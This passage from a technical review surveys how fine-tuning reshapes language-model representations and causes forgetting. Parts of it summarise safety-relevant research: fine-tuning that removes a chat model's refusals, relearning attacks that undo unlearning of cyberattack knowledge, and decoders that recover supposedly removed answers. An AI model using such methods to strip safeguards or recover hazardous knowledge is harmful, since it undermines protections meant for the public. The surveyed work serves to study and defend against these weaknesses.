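| 12 strongest | 69.2 | 82.1 | 66.0 | 79.7 |
| 700 weakest | not tested | 82.9 | not tested | 78.6 |

Removing the strongest directions improved performance before fine-tuning but reduced it afterwards, when the 68 strongest alone were almost enough for the task. Rajaee and Pilehvar concluded that the strongest directions had come to carry the essential linguistic knowledge. "Essential" is too strong, since both models did nearly as well without the top 12, and in RoBERTa, removing the 700 weakest directions did more damage than removing the 12 strongest. Still, a single strong direction mattered far more than a single weak one.

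Their other main finding was that fine-tuning greatly increased the number of elongated directions. They inferred this from isotropy scores measured with the top 12 directions removed. Fine-tuning lowered these scores from 0.59 to 0.22 for BERT and from 0.86 to 0.18 for RoBERTa, which suggests that more elongated directions remained in the fine-tuned representations. If fine-tuning also lengthened the vectors, that alone could lower the score, so comparing the full spectra would give better evidence.

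Rajaee and Pilehvar also reported that the clustered structure of the pretrained space faded. They meant different clusters from Zhou and Srikumar's, so the two findings need not conflict. They grouped all the word vectors by position, without labels, and in the pretrained models nearby words tended to have similar frequencies. Subtracting each cluster's average from its members raised BERT's score from 54.1 to 67.7 before fine-tuning but lowered it from 84.4 to 80.1 after fine-tuning. The subtraction removes the differences between clusters, so the drop could mean that a cluster's position had become useful for the task, rather than that the clusters had dissolved. Rajaee and Pilehvar's plots do show that the grouping by frequency had largely disappeared.

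The training objective also affects whether fine-tuning makes a space more or less even. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) compared versions of Llama that could attend to later words as well as earlier ones. Two of them had contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart. The one trained on labelled matches had the highest average cosine similarity between words of all the models compared, while the one trained without labels had the lowest, and its similarity tended to fall in the later layers.

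### A classifier that still works after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning changes which directions matter, a classifier trained on the base model might stop working on the fine-tuned one. Ahtesham and Zhong tested this in *Invariant Atoms* (September 2026) on seven models with roughly 7 to 16 billion weights. They had a language model write variants of 1,400 sentences that differed in meaning in one of seven ways, such as a different entity, a negation or a changed quantity. They trained a classifier to identify the type of change from the base model's representations, then applied it, without retraining, to two versions of the same model modified with LoRA. One was fine-tuned on 10,000 general instructions. The other was distilled, meaning its training also rewarded it for matching a teacher model's outputs.

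The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the full representations, followed by the average cosine between each base vector and its fine-tuned counterpart.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Distilled | Cosine, base to fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 87.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 0.77 |
| LLaMA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 89.2% | 89.4% | 89.2% | 0.96 |
| Qwen | 87.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0.94 |
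| GLM | 88.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek | 87.6% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 0.87 |
| Falcon | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% | 0.93 |

Accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point in every case except Falcon's fine-tuned version, which lost 2.9 points. The size of the drift did not predict the loss, since Mistral drifted furthest and lost no accuracy. Ahtesham and Zhong focused on 256 directions they had trained to respond to meaning and ignore wording, and with those the largest loss was 0.7 points, from 85.7% to 85.0%. Ordinary principal components were about as stable, so the result doesn't depend on their method.

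A second classifier, given the full vectors, was 98.6% to 100% accurate at identifying which of the three versions of a model had produced each one. Fine-tuning had therefore made the versions' vectors easy to tell apart while barely changing the directions that the first classifier used.

Reusing the old classifier tests preservation more strictly than training a new probe does. But the fine-tuning was light, and five of the seven models were already instruction-tuned or chat models. Heavier changes can break an old classifier, as prompt adaptation often did in Aleksandrov and colleagues' experiment.

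### Dimensionality

Clusters and individual directions describe parts of the cloud. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured its overall spread with two summaries of its spectrum, RankMe (the effective rank) and αReQ (the power-law exponent α). When a cloud expands into more directions, RankMe usually rises and αReQ falls. Li and colleagues computed both from the last-layer vector of each passage's last token, using about 15,000 passages of web text.

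While the loss fell steadily during pretraining of the OLMo-2 and Pythia model families, the dimensionality of their representations collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again as variance concentrated along the strongest directions. A simplified linear model reproduced this sequence when some tokens were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. Removing either condition eliminated the final contraction. In the linear model, a direction's singular value grows in proportion to its current size, so strong directions grow faster than weak ones.

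Li and colleagues studied checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. RankMe, a measure of effective dimensionality, rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. This result comes from one model and one order of training, so the fall during RLVR could depend on the earlier rise. Li and colleagues note that the DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one wrong answer, and that contrastive training increases dimensionality in vision models. The unusually high cosines in the supervised contrastive version of Llama are compatible with this, because an offset shared by all the vectors can raise cosines without affecting RankMe, which assumes centred vectors.

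The strongest statistical evidence linking geometry to behaviour comes from pretraining, where accuracy on a set of science questions correlated with RankMe at between −0.62 and −0.89 across the checkpoints of six models. Accuracy was higher when representations were more compact. But accuracy tends to improve as pretraining continues, so any measure that steadily rises or falls over the same period can correlate strongly with it.

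For SFT, Li and colleagues hypothesised that expansion reflects memorisation of the training examples and makes a model less robust on other data. They tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2 1B from different points in its pretraining, once on each of two conversation datasets, and having an AI judge compare each pair of models. As the starting point moved later, the win rate of one version over the other fell from 14% to 9%, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to the choice of dataset. The experiment relates behaviour to dimensionality before SFT (measured by RankMe), which rose with the amount of pretraining, so it doesn't directly test the effects of expansion during SFT.

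The evidence for RLVR is more direct because it comes from the same Tülu model. Li and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. On competition mathematics, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR beat the DPO model at k = 16 but lost to it at k = 256. This fits the idea that a contracted cloud of representations goes with less varied answers, but it compares two trends within one training run.

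Part of the link may also come from where the measurement is taken. The last layer's vector at the last token directly determines the next-token probabilities, so a model that has become more predictable could show a contraction there even if earlier layers had lost no information.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report on Qwen3-14B, describes a similar pattern of behaviour. After RL, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of only one problem out of 30. The comparison does not involve geometry. Li and colleagues call their own findings "primarily correlational".

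The weaker directions can matter even when the effective rank is low. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of OLMo-2 7B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 97% to 16%, and keeping the top 50 raised it only to 31%. When they removed the top ten, accuracy stayed at 97%. Before fine-tuning, BERT also did well without its strongest directions. For BERT, 68 directions were nearly enough only after training on a single task, and the reduced vectors were tested only on that task.

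### Whether the findings conflict

Separated clusters, longer directions and altered dimensionality can all be parts of the same change. Pushing 17 labels apart stretches the cloud of representations along at most 16 directions, because 17 points span at most 16 dimensions. The widening gaps in BERT would therefore be enough to produce elongated directions that carry information about the task. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work finding that a fully isotropic space is not always compatible with clusters and linear classification. It also warns that some conclusions about isotropy depend on fragile measures.

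Label clusters could separate in the same way during an expansion or a contraction, because the effect of wider gaps on the effective rank depends on how variance was distributed before fine-tuning. Suppose a cloud of representations has 200 directions, each with a variance of 1, and fine-tuning raises the variance of 16 of them to 25. The effective rank falls from 200 to 64. If one of the other 184 directions had a variance of 1,000 from the beginning, the same change would raise the effective rank from 3.8 to 8.9, because it would make that direction less dominant.

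The results so far are compatible, but this is a weak conclusion because the studies measured representations of different kinds of text. Zhou and Srikumar used labelled words, Rajaee and Pilehvar used the words in sentence pairs, Ahtesham and Zhong used short edited sentences, and Li and colleagues used passages of web text. Merchant and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning changes the representations in BERT's upper layers much more for text that resembles the fine-tuning data. SFT could therefore spread out the representations of general text while pulling examples of its own task into tight groups.

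A decisive comparison would train separate copies of one base model with SFT and RLVR on the same problems, stopping when both had drifted about equally far from the base model. Olmo 3 would be a practical starting point because its developers have already applied RLVR directly to the pretrained model. Researchers would run the same labelled inputs, including task examples and unrelated text, through every copy. They would then split the variance of the representations into variance between the labels' averages and variance among inputs with the same label, and compute the effective rank of each part.

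The claims that fine-tuning preserves representations and that it reorganises them can both be true if the published results describe different scales. In that case, the average representations of the labels should keep their relative positions, and a classifier trained on the original model's representations should still work, while the spread within each label grows under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and shrinks under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The claims conflict if the averages collapse together or change places on the same inputs.

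*From Plato to Aristotle* proposes a useful addition to comparisons of SFT with RL. For each fine-tuned model, it would measure the rank correlation between all the distances between inputs before and after fine-tuning, and the scatter of those distances around the best-fitting curve that never decreases. A high correlation with little scatter would mean that fine-tuning had resized the distances without rearranging the inputs. Pairs with different labels usually far outnumber pairs that share one, so the two kinds would need separate scores. Otherwise, stable distances between labels could hide a complete reshuffling among inputs that share a label.

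## Why training on some inputs disturbs others

A model processes every input with the same weights, so an update that improves its output on one input can change its output on any other. This lets the model generalise from its training examples, but it also means that fine-tuning can damage unrelated abilities. Most of the theory covers simple networks or very small updates, though it identifies a property of two inputs that determines how strongly training on one affects the other.

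### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways to train an image classifier made from a pretrained network and a new output layer, called the head, which turns the network's representation into a label. One method trains only the head, and the other trains the whole network. On new images of the same kind as the training images, training the whole network gave 85.1% accuracy on average, against 82.9% for training only the head. On ten sets of images that differed from the training images (photographs instead of sketches, for example), training only the head was more accurate, at 66.2% against 59.3%.

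Kumar and colleagues explain this using a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns the input x into a representation Bx, and the head v turns that into the output v·Bx. With squared loss, the gradient for B on one training example is 2 × error × vxᵀ. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and no update changes Bu. But the head applies to every input, so when v changes, the output for u changes too. The head has adapted to the new representations of the training inputs, but it is also applied to the old representations of inputs along u. They call this feature distortion.

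A model with only three weights can show how training on one input disturbs another. The model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where all three weights start at 1, and the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂). Its representation is the single number b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. This representation is already ideal because it weights x₁ and x₂ equally. Only the scale of the output is wrong. The model is trained on a single input, (1, 0), for which the correct output is 2.

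If only the head trains, v rises to 2. The model then gives 2 on the unseen input (0, 1), which is correct.

If everything trains, the loss is (vb₁ − 2)². Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes each weight at a rate equal to minus its derivative. Writing e for the error vb₁ − 2:

dv/dt = −2e·b₁

db₁/dt = −2e·v

db₂/dt = 0

The last rate is zero because b₂ multiplies x₂, which is 0 in the training input. The first two rates give

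d(v² − b₁²)/dt = 2v(−2e·b₁) − 2b₁(−2e·v) = 0

v² − b₁² starts at 0 and stays there, so v equals b₁ throughout training. Training stops when vb₁ = 2, so both end at √2, or about 1.41. The weight b₂ is still 1, so the model's output on (0, 1) is vb₂ ≈ 1.41 instead of 2.

Training everything improved the answer on (0, 1), which was 1 at the start, but by less than training the head alone. Stopping early would not help, because v climbs from 1 to 1.41 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer linear networks in general. If the pretrained representation is nearly ideal and the head starts far from its ideal value, the error on inputs outside the span of the training data stays above a fixed bound throughout training. In the image experiments, even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate using the unfamiliar test images, training everything reached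 only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the head alone.

The advantage of training only the head depends on a good pretrained representation. Suppose the true answer were 2x₁ + x₂, so that weighting the two coordinates equally is wrong. The correct answer on (0, 1) is then 1. Training everything gives 1.41, which is closer than the 2 from training only the head. Kumar and colleagues found this reversal with a weaker pretrained network. With that network, training everything scored 71% on unfamiliar images, and training only the head scored 66%. Training everything also scored higher when the test images closely resembled the training images, by 92.3% to 82.7%.

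### Fitting the head first

The remedy is to train the head alone first and then the whole network. In the example, the first stage takes v to 2, which brings the loss to zero, so the second stage changes nothing. A real network still has some error after the first stage, but the second stage has less of it to remove. Across the image datasets, this method averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones, the best result on both. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images in one dataset, a set of satellite photographs (51.8% against 56.5%). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features were poor for that dataset.

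They also measured how far the representations of a set of animal photographs moved. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. With the head fitted first, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009, so this remedy clearly keeps representations near their starting point. The evidence for distortion is weaker. In the theory, representations outside the training directions do not move at all, but here the unfamiliar images moved 89% as far as the familiar ones. This is presumably because the two groups share most of their directions. For example, the training set had black bears and the test set had brown bears. The unfamiliar images did move less, as the theory predicts, but the measurement can't establish that this difference caused the loss of accuracy.

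*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the analysis to transformers that classify text and gives a second reason why the method works. When only the head trains, its weights grow much larger than in ordinary fine-tuning, because scaling up the scores is one of the few ways left to reduce the loss. With a larger head, a smaller change in the representation produces the same change in the output. In the three-weight example, raising b₁ by 0.1 raises the prediction on (1, 0) by 0.1 when v is 1, but by 0.2 when v is 2. A large head can also make the model's probabilities a poor match for how often it is right, but dividing the scores by a suitable constant after training corrects this.

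SFT of a chat model keeps the output matrix from pretraining, which already suits the representations, instead of adding a new head. Feature distortion caused by a random head therefore explains the behaviour of BERT-style classifiers better than it explains forgetting in current language models, which needs a more general explanation.

### The tangent-space view

Let g(x) be the gradient of a network's output for input x, a list of how much the output would change per unit change in each weight. If the weights change by a small amount Δ, the output changes by about g(x)·Δ. A step of gradient descent on a training input x′ moves the weights by a multiple of g(x′), so

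change in output for x ≈ −η · s · g(x)·g(x′)

where η is the learning rate and s is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for x′. The dot product g(x)·g(x′) is called the neural tangent kernel. If the two gradients are at right angles, a small step on x′ has no effect on x. The more they overlap, the larger the effect. In this approximation the network is a linear model whose inputs are the gradients, and "tangent" refers to replacing a curved function by the straight line that touches it at the starting weights.

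In the three-weight model, the gradient with respect to (v, b₁, b₂) is (1, 1, 0) for the input (1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) for (0, 1). The dot product of the first gradient with itself is 2, and its dot product with the second is 1. Raising the output on (1, 0) by 1 should therefore raise the output on (0, 1) by 0.5, to 1.5. The exact answer was 1.41 because the gradients changed during training. All the overlap comes from the head weight v, the only weight that both inputs use.

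In the feature distortion example, the input (0, 1) needed the same increase as (1, 0), but the overlap was too small to provide it. When a model already answers a question correctly, the ideal change is zero, so overlap cannot help and may do damage. Generalisation and interference are the same effect, named according to whether the model's output for the other input needed to change.

Gradient overlap also depends on the representations. If a weight matrix multiplies representation h for one input and h′ for another, the overlap between the two inputs' gradients for that matrix is h·h′ times the overlap between their gradients at the matrix's output. Two inputs will therefore affect each other strongly if both their representations and their output gradients are similar.

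In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether real fine-tuning behaves this way. They required the output to change roughly linearly with the weights and the gradients to be about the same after training as before. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. To avoid adding a new head, they turned each task into filling in a blank, so that a film review might end with "It was" and the model would choose between "great" and "terrible". A classifier built only on the fixed gradients did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks, and 8 tasks consistently met both requirements.

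The gap between the gradient classifier and fine-tuning depended heavily on how the task was worded. On tasks where the gap was 3 points with a blank to fill in, it was as large as 16 points with a new head. The gradient classifier's worst failure was on sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon. With 16 examples per label, it scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that if a task resembles pretraining, the model can nearly do it already and needs only a small change.

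These results come from tiny datasets and a lenient test of linearity, which a task passed if the linear approximation recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning is not always in the linear regime. They prove that penalising the squared distance from the base weights keeps it closer to that regime, although too strong a penalty can hurt performance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues from recent evidence that language model fine-tuning is nearly linear, but adds that linearised networks miss much of how networks learn features. The linear approximation is probably more accurate for short training runs than for SFT on millions of examples.

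### A lower bound on spillover

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves that some disturbance can be unavoidable in this regime. The paper defines fine-tuning spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs over a chosen set of evaluation inputs, which can be any inputs a developer did not mean to affect.

The gradients of the training examples span a subspace of the space of all weights. A step of length 1 along any direction in that subspace changes the evaluation outputs by some average squared amount. The smallest such amount, over all directions in the subspace, is at least γ², and γ is the tangent-space overlap. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

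- The loss is squared error, and gradient descent fits the training examples exactly.
- The examples are few, and their gradients are linearly independent.
- The gradients change slowly as the weights move away from the base model.
- The initial errors on the examples are small enough for the weights to stay nearby.

Under these conditions,

spillover ≥ c · (γ‖r‖/σ)²

where ‖r‖ is the length of the list of initial errors, σ is the largest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the training gradients, and c is a constant.

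The proof has three parts. First, a small change to the weights changes the training outputs by at most about σ times its length, so the weights must move by at least ‖r‖/(2σ) to fit the examples. The factor of 2 allows for changes in the gradients. Second, each step of gradient descent combines the gradients of the training examples, so almost all of this movement lies in the subspace those gradients span. Third, any movement within that subspace changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ times its length, on average.

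In the three-weight model with (0, 1) as the only evaluation input, the training direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Its dot product with (1, 0, 1) is 1/√2, so γ is about 0.71. The initial error is 1 and σ is √2, so γ‖r‖/σ is 0.5, the same change that the tangent approximation predicted.

Keeping the weights close to the base model therefore does not prevent spillover. A distance penalty makes the update smaller but does not necessarily change its direction, and fitting the examples still requires the update. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with linear models and small nonlinear ones, including a network with one attention layer. In that network, a distance penalty reduced movement considerably, but spillover was high when overlap was high.

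Their experiment on the distance between inputs is less convincing. They argue that distance does not explain spillover, because spillover grew as the evaluation inputs moved further from the training inputs. But they created that distance by multiplying the variance of the evaluation inputs by up to 80. In a linear model, the squared change in output grows in proportion to that variance whatever the direction of the update, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of distance itself.

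The theorem is also limited for language models because it assumes squared error, while standard SFT uses cross-entropy loss. Because γ depends on the least disruptive training direction, a single direction with no effect on the evaluation inputs makes the bound zero, however much the other directions disturb those inputs. Adding examples or outputs adds directions. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, often over 100,000, so even a small training set could make the bound very weak. A low γ is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning is safe. The bound also doesn't separate damage from benefit, since it counts the improvement on (0, 1) as spillover.

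Awasthi and colleagues offer the theorem as a plausible explanation for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They did not test it on a language model.

### Interference among similar facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the broader idea that overlap determines what gets disturbed, using Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They asked a model each factual question many times, varying the examples in the prompt, and kept the facts it always got right (known) and those it never got right (unknown). They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

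In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on those held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy ended at 95.8% when the training data contained only known facts, and at 78.0% when it also contained new ones. This loss of correct answers came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning on questions and answers alone.

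Training a model on new facts might disturb what it already knows by teaching it to guess, by using up its capacity, or by interfering with existing facts that have similar representations. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. The names in one condition recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while those in the other were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both conditions. With a million new facts, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points for the name-like places, but with identifiers it never fell by more than 4 points, regardless of the number of facts. Guessing and lack of capacity should have affected both conditions about equally, so the difference suggests interference.

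They then made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts, with the cosine measured in the base model's last layer.

| Invented places | Mean cosine with real cities before fine-tuning | Drop in accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
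| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The base model's geometry, measured before any training, correctly predicted how the amounts of forgetting would rank. It is less clear which kind of similarity matters, because name-like places also share tokens with real cities, and replacing tokens reduces both this overlap and the cosine similarity. Testing invented places that the model treats as cities but that share no tokens with the held-out cities would help separate the two effects.

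Kaplan and colleagues also measured how the model's representations of the held-out entities changed. They took the layer-14 vector at the last token of each entity's name and computed 1 minus its cosine with the original vector. This drift reached about 5% in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) for both kinds of invented place, which they attribute to the model learning the format. It stayed there when the places had random identifiers but rose to about 11% when they had name-like ones. So learning about invented places moved the representations of entities that never appeared in training. The cosines can't show whether those entities also moved relative to one another, but RSA on the same vectors could.

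To explain why overlap matters, they treat the model's factual knowledge as a single matrix that links a vector for each subject, its key k, to a vector for each answer, u. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece adds a small term to this matrix, which changes the score for Greece when the question is about Milan by

η · u_Greece·(u_Greece − ū) · k_Bergadena·k_Milan

where ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. Like the gradient overlap for a single weight matrix, this multiplies a part that depends on the answers by a part that depends on the representations. The model forgets where Milan is when the score for some other country overtakes the score for Italy. New facts push towards different countries and partly cancel, so the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the sum of squared overlaps. Facts that the model held with a wide margin should survive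 longest.

The formula fits the ranking in the table but not the size of the effects. A million identifiers with a mean cosine of 0.45 give a sum of squared overlaps of at least 200,000 on average. The sum for 10,000 name-like places could not exceed 10,000 even if every cosine were 1. By the formula, the identifiers should have caused more forgetting than the places, but they caused at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. Perhaps an offset shared by all the vectors inflates the last-layer cosines. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and use it only to predict rankings.

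### Penalising changes in the output

If the harm lies in unintended changes to a model's outputs, training can penalise those changes directly. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on known and new facts together, penalising it whenever its token probabilities departed from the teacher's. The drop on held-out facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model finished within 1.5 points of ordinary SFT on the new facts. In the experiment with name-like places, drift stayed near 5%, as it had with random identifiers.

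Penalising distance in weight space worked much less well. With a penalty of comparable strength on the squared distance from an earlier checkpoint, forgetting in the name-like experiment was still near 10 points. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting only by stopping the model from learning the new facts. This agrees with what Awasthi and colleagues found in their small networks. The success of self-distillation is consistent with their theorem, which sets only a minimum for spillover, but it shows that ordinary SFT caused far more forgetting than learning these facts required.

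Training only the attention weights also protected the held-out facts, leaving accuracy at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. This method may suit a developer who wants to change only a model's style. Kaplan and colleagues compared the methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training. An AI judge preferred the models' answers to a reference 50.5%, 52.3% and 47.2% of the time, respectively.

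In all these cases, models stopped giving correct answers they had given before, but Kaplan and colleagues note that interference may disrupt a model's recall of a fact without erasing it.

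## Whether lost behaviour means lost representations

When a fine-tuned model stops giving an answer it used to get right, training may have erased the representations that the answer depends on, or it may have only suppressed them, leaving them in place but unused. A suppressed ability can return after a little more training, which helps a developer who lost it by accident but is a problem for one who meant to remove it, for example because it concerned weapons.

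### How to tell suppression from erasure

When a model loses an ability after fine-tuning, a linear probe can show that the underlying information is still there. Rewording the prompt tests whether the model can still use that information. If a different wording brings back the right answers, training can't have erased what they depend on. A third test is to retrain the model briefly and compare how fast it regains the ability with how fast a model that never had the ability learns it. The retraining examples must not contain the answers being tested, or the model may learn them again.

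A success on any of these tests is more informative than a failure. A probe can miss information that is there, a researcher may not find the right prompt, and an intact ability can be slow to return if training strongly suppressed it.

### Earlier evidence for suppression

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers that learn several tasks in sequence, using a shared network with a separate output layer for each task. An old output layer can fail when later training has only rearranged the shared representation, so they measured what the representation had lost by training new linear probes on the old task's data before and after the network learned the next task.

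In one experiment, a network was trained on half the classes in a set of small photographs, then on the other half. The network's accuracy on the first half fell from about 85% to 64%, but the probe's accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. In an earlier study of the same setup, the CKA between the last block's representations before and after training on the second half was just 0.22, which would suggest a much greater loss.

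Probing did show losses over longer sequences of tasks. After ten tasks, accuracy on the first task had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, and a new probe reached only 64.8%. The 64.8% may overstate how much of the first task's representation survived, because the nine later tasks used similar photographs and could have taught the network features that also help with the first.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found in 2024 that a different prompt can restore capabilities a language model seems to have lost, according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) reports restoring performance on earlier tasks by supplying a correct line of reasoning and, separately, by changing the prompt, for example by adding text unrelated to the task. The prompt change is stronger evidence that the model kept the capability, since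 a correct line of reasoning may contain most of the answer.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of a completely obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on ten refusals, none of them from the original safety data, and the share rose to about 99%. This suggests that the model had kept the representations it needed to refuse, but refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model without any safety training might also learn it from ten examples.

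Their main experiment dealt with this problem by using invented facts. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, then on questions about those people, and then on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of the last stage. To test for suppression, they trained checkpoints from this stage for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. A model that had lost the facts needed for the other half should score close to zero. The checkpoints from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the final one still scored 96%.

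Zheng and colleagues also tracked the direction in which each layer's representations varied most. It shifted during the first 150 steps, and the rest of the stage nearly reversed that shift. Comparing only the start and end of the stage would have shown almost no change, although accuracy on the old questions was still only about 20% at the end.

### Whether unlearning can be reversed

Machine unlearning is fine-tuning intended to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or hazardous biology, without training a new model from scratch. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether brief retraining could undo unlearning. In one set of experiments, they gave Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, a hundred removal requests in a row. They carried out each request using gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the chosen texts less probable. They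 then briefly retrained the model on all the removed texts.

The table shows accuracy on those texts, which was 78.9% at the start, and how far the average representation had moved from its original position. This distance is measured in the plane of the original model's two strongest directions and averaged over layers.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Distance after unlearning | Distance after retraining |
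|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133 | 105 |

At the two lower learning rates, accuracy after retraining was higher than it had been originally, so the model must have learned something from seeing the texts again. Texts that were not targeted for removal give better evidence of suppression. At the middle learning rate, accuracy on these fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, then returned to 65.0%, although the retraining data did not include them. Prompt attacks and worked examples in the prompt could not restore performance in models in this state, so the failure of a prompt is poor evidence of erasure.

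The distance measured before retraining did distinguish the models that would recover from the one that would not. But that model, trained at the highest rate, had lost everything, and its accuracy on the other texts was 1.8% even after retraining. The distance therefore revealed general damage, which is much easier to detect than the loss of one body of knowledge.

Xu and colleagues looked for permanent removal without general damage and found one case that they call "seemingly irreversible". A method that changes only the most influential weights reduced accuracy on the removed texts from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Using unrelated data made this a lenient test, because in their main experiments retraining on as little as a tenth of the removed texts was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on other texts also fell by 14 points.

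Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They had Llama 3.1 8B unlearn a set of questions about cyberattacks, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%, splitting the questions so that the two groups shared as little information as possible. Accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7% after a common unlearning method that pushes representations of the unwanted text towards a random vector. Retraining raised it to 54.6%. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the model after unlearning.

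Xiao and colleagues explain this recovery by the directions in which unlearning moves the representations. Most of the movement was along the few directions with the highest variance. Retraining reversed a large part of it in those directions, often over 90%, but much less in the low-variance ones. Their linearised analysis, which resembles the tangent-space approximation, predicts that after T steps of retraining the fraction reversed along a direction with variance σ² is about

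1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

This suggests that unlearning should avoid the high-variance directions. For the method above, excluding them only from the loss lowered accuracy after retraining from 54.6% to just 53.9%. The best combination used a different unlearning loss and also removed the high-variance directions from the gradients. Its accuracy was 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after retraining, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by only 0.4 points. This is a real improvement, but a model can resist a limited amount of retraining without the knowledge having been erased.

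Knowledge can also remain readable in a model's representations when it no longer appears in the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that this is possible because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 5 and 4 give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and 1. If the output matrix maps some direction to an equal change in every score, the representations can hold any amount of information along that direction without affecting the output.

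They then looked for such information in models after unlearning. For each layer, they trained a decoder to produce the removed answers from that layer's representations, using 80% of the questions for training and 20% for testing. In one example, Llama 2 7B gave 2004 as the year of an event in a news story it was supposed to have unlearned, but a decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The decoders recovered substantial information across three benchmarks, including from models that had appeared to have lost it when tested with linear probes. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's output matrix and then trains on most of the questions, so it may also learn to guess typical answers. Running the same decoders on a model that never saw the texts would measure how much they guess.

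### An experiment with known rules

Suppression appears common in these results, but they come from a few points in training and don't establish how long it lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked behaviour and representations through very long fine-tuning runs. They used an artificial language so they would know exactly which rules the model had learned and which of those fine-tuning left out.

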